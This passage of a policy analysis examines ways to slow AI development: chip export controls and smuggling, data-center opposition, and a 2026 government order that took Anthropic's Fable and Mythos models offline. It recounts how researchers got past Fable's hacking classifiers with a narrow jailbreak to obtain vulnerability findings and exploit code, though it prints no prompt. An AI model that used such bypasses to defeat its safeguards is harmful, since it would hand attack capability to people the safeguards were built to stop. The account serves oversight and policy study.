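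After that, the policy changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It would have required licenses for chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 chip in April and announced in May that it would not enforce the Biden rule. In July it allowed H20 sales again, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

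In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January. It provides for case-by-case review and limits the volume of each product going to China to half of what American customers buy.

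The administration was also cautious about adding companies to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. A government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but in June 2026 officials were still holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

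Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries without breaking the rules. The US government had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains, but the bill had not become law by early December. Kimi K3 made closing the gap more urgent. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping how Chinese developers rented chips abroad.

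BIS closed much of the gap on November 19, without waiting for Congress, by attaching a condition to the chips. Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers later changes in how a data center uses its chips. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

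"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would take almost two years to train the example model. But 32 chips, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, are only 4% of the threshold. The rule therefore restricts large training runs and large hosting businesses, while Chinese companies can still rent chips on a small scale.

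Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so it is too early to measure the full effect. Nvidia had meanwhile stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also said that the smaller cloud companies it supplies would have to verify who was using its chips and where.

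### Smuggled and rented chips

The highest recent estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 chips, or 75 times as many as the example training run uses.

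Most of the firm's evidence is private, but some comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which don't need a license. However, servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

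The prices suggest that many of these were AI servers, but they don't show which chips were inside, and some could have been H200s that Nvidia was allowed to sell. The 1.5 gigawatt figure is therefore much less certain than the existence of a large trade through third countries.

The best-known allegation concerns Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars Nvidia from selling these chips to Chinese companies. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. His argument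 does not settle whether Moonshot used the chips.

If Kratsios was right, Moonshot also got around Chinese import controls (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). More evidence appeared in November, when Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, which is enough to run models or do experiments but far too few to train a model like Kimi K3 in a reasonable time.

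The November rule had some immediate effect. Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

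Large companies with much to lose tend to obey export law, as Netscape did in the 1990s. But canceled contracts don't show that Chinese developers will train fewer models, because they may find chips elsewhere. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A rule about compute has to set a threshold, such as the amount of training compute that brings a developer under a law or the largest cluster a foreign company may rent. Even if everyone obeys the rule, the threshold gradually becomes less effective because developers learn to train similarly capable models with less compute.

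Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper mainly because of algorithmic progress. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better methods halved the computing needed for this task about every nine months, while the computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years.

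Language models may improve at a different rate, but if the compute they need also halved every nine months, the example model would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP after about eight months. After three years it would take only a sixteenth of the original compute, and 625 H100s could train it in 52 days. A Chinese company could then rent enough chips without reaching the new American threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would cover more and more small developers it was not meant to regulate.

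Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, lets a developer benefit from compute it never bought. The new model still needs its own main phase of training, but its FLOP count leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of repeatedly changing how it got access, to avoid detection (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). If he is right, Moonshot indirectly benefited from American chips without importing them. Anthropic can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but nobody can do that when the distiller runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

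Reinforcement learning also weakens thresholds. After the main phase of training, a model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The formula above does not count this computing, so two models with the same result can differ greatly in ability. A law can require developers to count it, but it is harder for outsiders to estimate. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which scattered groups of older chips can do with little communication between them.

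Developers can also spread the main phase over several sites. The chips in a training run normally have to exchange results after every step, so they are kept close together on very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their results. Splitting the work this way doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so a law that counts a model's training FLOP still covers it, but it can get around a limit on the size of one data center. BIS anticipated this and adds up the chips in "linked" data centers, which share work and data as a single network. It is less clear whether that would cover a developer that rented from several unrelated companies.

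### What falling costs do to a lead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance. If training became ten times cheaper, a model that used to cost $100 million would cost $10 million, which many more companies could afford. A developer with $1 billion could train a model that would once have cost $10 billion.

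The largest developers can therefore stay ahead while others catch up to the abilities of their older models. They can extend their lead if they increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret. But their lead shrinks in areas where performance has a ceiling, because there is little left to gain. They can also give up their lead by publishing their weights.

Whether chip controls work therefore depends on what a government wants from them. If it wants its own developers to stay ahead of a rival's, the performance effect helps, and the controls could remain useful for many years. If it wants to keep everyone from gaining an ability such as designing biological weapons, the controls will eventually fail because of the access effect, and can only provide time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time to build defenses with the leading models, though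 they warn that these models may not give defenders an advantage in biotechnology.

### Buying time or speeding up substitutes?

Supporters of the controls can point out that the supply chain is hard to replace. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and China had received only about 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022. That share is small partly because American companies spend much more. But in 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's main problem was the restrictions on advanced chips, not money. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) also describes Moonshot's computing resources as comparatively limited.

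Critics think the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and use them more efficiently. Rhodium Group's *All In* called the 2023 rules a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China sped up its efforts to replace American technology. In *Export Controls*, Reinsch expected the controls to achieve their objective in the short run but thought they could weaken the United States in the long run. Chipmakers that lose Chinese customers have less money for research, while their Chinese competitors have more. Castellano's *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (2026), written for investors, suggests that Huawei and Cambricon could benefit most.

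Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers increasingly make progress through better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek's cheap and capable models, and a 2023 Huawei phone that surprised American officials. The phone's 7-nanometer chip was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow a Chinese manufacturer to make. But the manufacturer, SMIC, had already shipped a simpler 7-nanometer chip before the controls began, so the controls can't have caused that advance. DeepSeek's success shows that a developer can do a lot with limited compute, but it might have done more with additional chips. Chatham House still accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and recommends adding compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers.

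The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI development somewhat and encouraged China to make its own chips. But China's own import restrictions suggest that its government wants domestic chips regardless of American policy, which weakens the claim that American policy is the main cause of the shift. Researchers measure a lag of roughly three to eight months between Chinese and American models. Part of that lag would presumably exist anyway, and nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would be without the controls.

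These controls are an imperfect test of what public alarm could achieve. Alarm among officials helped produce the November rule. Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the rule followed Kimi K3's release and came during a scandal involving Huang and an alleged Chinese spy, which increased scrutiny of Nvidia in both parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. But the officials mainly feared that China would get powerful AI, rather than that anyone at all would get it.

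A public that was afraid of AI itself would want limits on American developers too. The government could impose these more easily than it can police chips in Malaysia, because the data centers are in the United States and their owners are known. But the limits would hold back some of the country's most valuable companies while China kept training, a problem that export controls avoid. So far, Americans who object to AI have put more pressure on data centers planned for their own towns than on the supply of chips.

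## Can public opposition to data centers slow AI?

A large data center is the part of AI most like a nuclear reactor, because it stands in one place and needs land, power, usually water, and permits from several public bodies. American opponents have used these constraints to stop dozens of projects since 2025, and many of the politicians who won office in November 2026 want tighter limits. But most of the canceled projects were at an early stage, and developers can often build elsewhere. By mid-2026, opposition had barely changed the capacity companies were likely to have by the end of the year, though it could matter more later in the decade.

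### Who can stop a data center?

Local governments have the most direct power, because zoning rules determine what owners may build on their land. A council can refuse to rezone farmland for industry, reject a particular project or ban data centers. State agencies issue environmental permits. Utilities and grid operators decide when a site can connect to the grid, and a state can order them to delay the connection.

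Several small obstacles can delay a project as much as one refusal. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an Oracle campus in New Mexico that was going to generate its own electricity at two gas plants. The requested limit for each plant was just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which a plant counts as a major polluter. State officials calculated that one of them could emit up to 521 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April 2026 to July.

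Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but they also needed gas from a new pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June, Oracle still said it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it in 2029.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

The published counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, includes projects that opponents only delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its figures for early 2026. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that stopped because of community opposition. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations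 on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) summarizes the cancellations counted by the news site Heatmap, and CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* gives the power those projects would have used.

| Who counts | What counts | Period | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Canceled | All of 2025 | 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
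| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae uses a narrower definition, so the drop from 45 projects to 16 does not mean that opposition collapsed over the summer. By Relae's count, cancellations rose from seven in the same quarter of 2025 to 16. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The dollar totals are less informative because they reflect what developers planned to spend. A short delay to a $10 billion campus can add $10 billion to Data Center Watch's total.

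Power capacity is a better guide to how much computing a project would have supported. The 4.7 gigawatts canceled in 2025 is almost as much as the 5 gigawatts that Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found under construction and due to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say Sightline's figure is far too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They also report that large users have asked to connect more than 1,000 gigawatts to American grids. The canceled capacity is less than half of one percent of those requests.

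Both comparisons are misleading. Most canceled projects had not reached construction, so Sightline's 5 gigawatts never included them, and most of the 1,000 gigawatts consists of speculative projects that will not be built.

### Moratoriums

By late July 2026, at least 100 localities had adopted a moratorium, or temporary halt, on data center approvals, and at least 15 states had considered one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Some of the local moratoriums aren't currently blocking any projects. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium although nobody had proposed a data center there, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Superior, Wisconsin, adopted one after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring town in Minnesota, where Superior's rules don't apply.

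On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year. In June the state legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to the North Dakota Legislature's review of other states' policies. Hochul's order affects real demand, since more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026)). Maine nearly acted first, but its governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one popular project. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in Maine.

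Texas matters much more. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of large projects and a pause in connecting new data centers to the grid. In *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*, Gaus (2026) expected this to cool the market. In April, the state's main grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand.

Developers could not avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of AI data centers above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. They want to use the pause as leverage to regulate AI itself, a broader aim than protecting a town's water supply.

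A data center moratorium had little support in Congress in July 2026, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). Later that month, Frank Pallone, the Democrat most likely to lead the House committee that handles energy, threatened a moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Other leading House Democrats joined the call on November 17, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (News From The States, 2026). President Trump supports the industry and could veto any such bill.

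### The November elections

On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

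About 77% of the people who voted on these measures opposed data centers, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). That figure overstates national opposition. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many votes took place where opponents had already organized.

Data centers also featured in bigger races. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, though they were not among the top issues for most voters (Associated Press, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, ABC News, 2026). Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it examined support tighter rules and 12 support bans or moratoriums. One of the winners, Gina Hinojosa, had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium in Texas before she defeated him (Ruddock,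 *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A Newsweek analysis reported in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose. This doesn't prove that they lost because of data centers, since the national swing toward Democrats could explain the pattern if many of them were Republicans. But candidates of both parties thought the issue was politically dangerous. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley had opposed a moratorium but came out in favor of one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won.

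### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

Most opponents talk about local harms. According to Brookings, the most common worries in polls are environmental damage, costs and having a huge facility nearby. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. In Texas, ranchers worried about water. Brookings adds that some people also fear that AI will take jobs or give technology companies too much power, and see data centers as the visible form of those companies.

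Americans are also uneasy about AI itself. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (reported in Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

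By comparison, 59% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own community, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. These figures come from separate surveys, so we can't tell from them how many people oppose a local project because they fear AI. An Ohio poll that Trapnell cites found that 71% favored a temporary ban on new data centers. That suggests the objection goes beyond people's own neighborhoods, but electricity costs could explain it just as well as fear of AI.

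The motive matters because companies can address concerns about bills and water. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers. If such offers satisfy people, opposition could fade while AI keeps growing just as fast. The offers would not satisfy people who object to AI itself, but they may be a minority at a zoning hearing.

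### Do blocked projects move elsewhere?

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that experienced developers rarely abandon a project when one site fails. Large companies buy land in several places. If a council looks likely to reject a proposal, the developer often withdraws it before the vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection. The developer then applies in a friendlier county or submits a new design.

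SemiAnalysis's forecasts are the best available test of whether opposition has reduced capacity. Over the six months to June 2026, its estimate of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would have in their own North American data centers at the end of the year changed by about 1%, and its estimate for data centers that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has an interest in calling its rivals' work poor, which its article does at length. Even so, it identified serious delays, including Oracle's.

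However, a forecast for the end of 2026 cannot show much about projects that were not due to open until later. More than four years can pass between buying land and finishing a data center, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect most early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, if at all. The article also appeared before the orders in New York and Texas and the November elections. If opposition slows construction, most of the effect should appear from 2028 onward.

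One early sign of a slowdown is that the construction pipeline in the main North American markets shrank from 6,350 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 5,994 a year later, according to figures from the property company CBRE quoted by Briefly. This was the first decline since 2020, and it happened while demand was surging. But developers may have moved to smaller markets, which these figures leave out. Shortages of power and equipment also delay projects. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists them alongside opposition as reasons Sightline expected 30–50% of the projects due in 2026 to fall behind schedule.

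Moving abroad is harder than moving to the next county, and the November export rule makes it even harder for some companies. A developer would presumably try other states first, so scattered local bans are unlikely to send much computing overseas. A long national moratorium would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

### One model needs only a small share

Even a fall in total data center capacity would not necessarily prevent any particular model from being trained. The training run in the previous section used 10,000 chips for 52 days. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that takes about 20 megawatts, which is also the threshold in the Sanders bill. A single 250-megawatt data center could hold about 125,000 of these chips and finish the same run in just over four days.

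The largest training runs use hundreds of thousands of chips, so they need the kind of campuses that towns now oppose. But these campuses already exist. CoreWeave, one of the companies that rent out AI chips, expects to have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, enough for about 850,000 chips. American moratoriums stop new construction but leave existing data centers alone, unlike Germany's nuclear phase-out, which closed reactors that were already running. Data center owners can also replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same power.

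A shortage of capacity would mostly affect how widely and at what price companies can offer AI, and how many experiments they can run. A developer short of chips would probably limit its customers' use before it gave up training its best model. Fewer experiments could still slow progress, because developers need them to find better methods, but the slowdown would be gradual and spread across the industry.

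Blocking a data center has even less effect on models that people can already download. A server with eight modern chips can run one copy of Kimi K3 and uses roughly 16 kilowatts. That is less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold in any of these state or national proposals.

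## How firmly can the law hold a developer that hosts its own model?

A moratorium on new data centers doesn't stop the models already running in existing ones. To stop those, a government has to act on the company that runs them. The US government did this by letter in June 2026. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, but Anthropic obeyed it, and within hours all users lost access to two of the world's most capable AI models. California and New York have passed laws for large developers that have a firmer legal basis, but these mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and neither lets an official stop a release.

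### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

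Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

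At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for any foreign national to use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, leaving only its older models available.

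Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report and testing a new classifier. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

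### Was the response too broad?

Anthropic objected from the start that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a minor flaw. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. This jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behavior, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

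Anthropic's later tests strengthened its case. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, an attacker could still get everything described in the report elsewhere after the shutdown.

Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot to lose. But R Street quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the prompts were questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic also says government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

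The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable differs from Mythos only in its safeguards. On June 12 officials could not be sure that the first jailbreak would be the only one. That explains why they hurried better than it explains why the order restricted only foreigners, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

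Alarm may not have been the government's only motive. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An official who feared the ability itself would have wanted to restrict those models too, though this does not prove that the government was retaliating.

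The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but never explained what Fable had to do with military intelligence.

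The main dispute is over whether using a hosted model counts as receiving it. Besides transfers abroad, American law controls "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. If that answer is not a release of the model, the deemed-export rule gave the department no power to stop foreigners in the United States from using Fable.

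Past practice supports the critics. The Commerce Department has not traditionally treated cloud computing as an export, which is why the House passed its remote access bill. The department also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The November rule on rented chips does not settle the question because it does not cover who may use a model.

The government could reply that access amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably does not make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

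Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But the letter named the models and required a license for all foreign use, even for help with a student's essay or a recipe. To justify that, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

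The law most clearly covers the weights themselves. Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them probably receive controlled technology, or would if the government listed the weights properly. But Rozenshtein points out that a rule aimed at those employees could exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government on June 23. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court had little left to cancel.

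Anthropic might well have won such a case, but it did not bring one. Its investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that it still relied heavily on federal contracts. Such a company has much more to lose than an anonymous programmer posting gun files, so it has strong reasons to obey first and negotiate afterwards, even if it thinks an order is unlawful.

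### What the shutdown cost

The order worked faster than any other restriction covered so far. Germany took three days to suspend its oldest reactors, while Anthropic took less than seven hours to withdraw both models worldwide. R Street argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because a user can hide behind a VPN and an American can forward Fable's answers to anyone. This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it doesn't apply to a complete shutdown, which a VPN can't get around.

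But the speed depended on also cutting off people the order did not cover. American citizens, whom it did not restrict, lost access along with everyone else. So did the organizations that were using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and the first of them to regain access waited two weeks. With more notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked customers' identities and kept serving those the order allowed.

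The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes several developers that took advantage of this. Two days after the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open-weight model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

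These are sales pitches, though, and they don't show how many customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. That rise took more than a year, so a shutdown of less than three weeks can't have caused it. The more likely lasting effect is that foreign governments and large companies keep a second model ready, which would make the next American shutdown less disruptive to them and also less effective.

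### Standing rules for large developers

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Few existing rules provide such a process. The table compares two state laws, the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary American framework and a draft that senators discussed in September 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
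|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None |
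| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training for the strictest duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Framework under the June 2026 executive order | Set by a classified test | None; developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access | None | None on paper |
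| Senate draft of September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | None made public | The government could block a release, and the developer could appeal to a federal court |

The example training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well above the European threshold but less than a fifth of California's, which is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to reach California's threshold. California also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting computing from the main training phase to those later stages.

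The fines differ even more. A state fine of a million dollars is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation, while a developer with 50 billion euros in annual revenue could owe the European Union 1.5 billion. The state laws therefore rely mainly on publicity, since a company that breaks its own published plan gives journalists, investors and opposing lawyers something to use against it. But the company writes the plan itself, so it can promise little.

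Neither state law would have done much about the June jailbreak. The incidents that California requires developers to report mostly involve actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report a jailbreak that hurt nobody. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated removed that ban.

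The European law is the strongest of the three. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order changes before it considers a recall, and a developer can challenge its decisions in court. This process takes far longer than one evening, so the law would work poorly against a jailbreak that criminals were already using, but much better against a company that kept ignoring a known danger.

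### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

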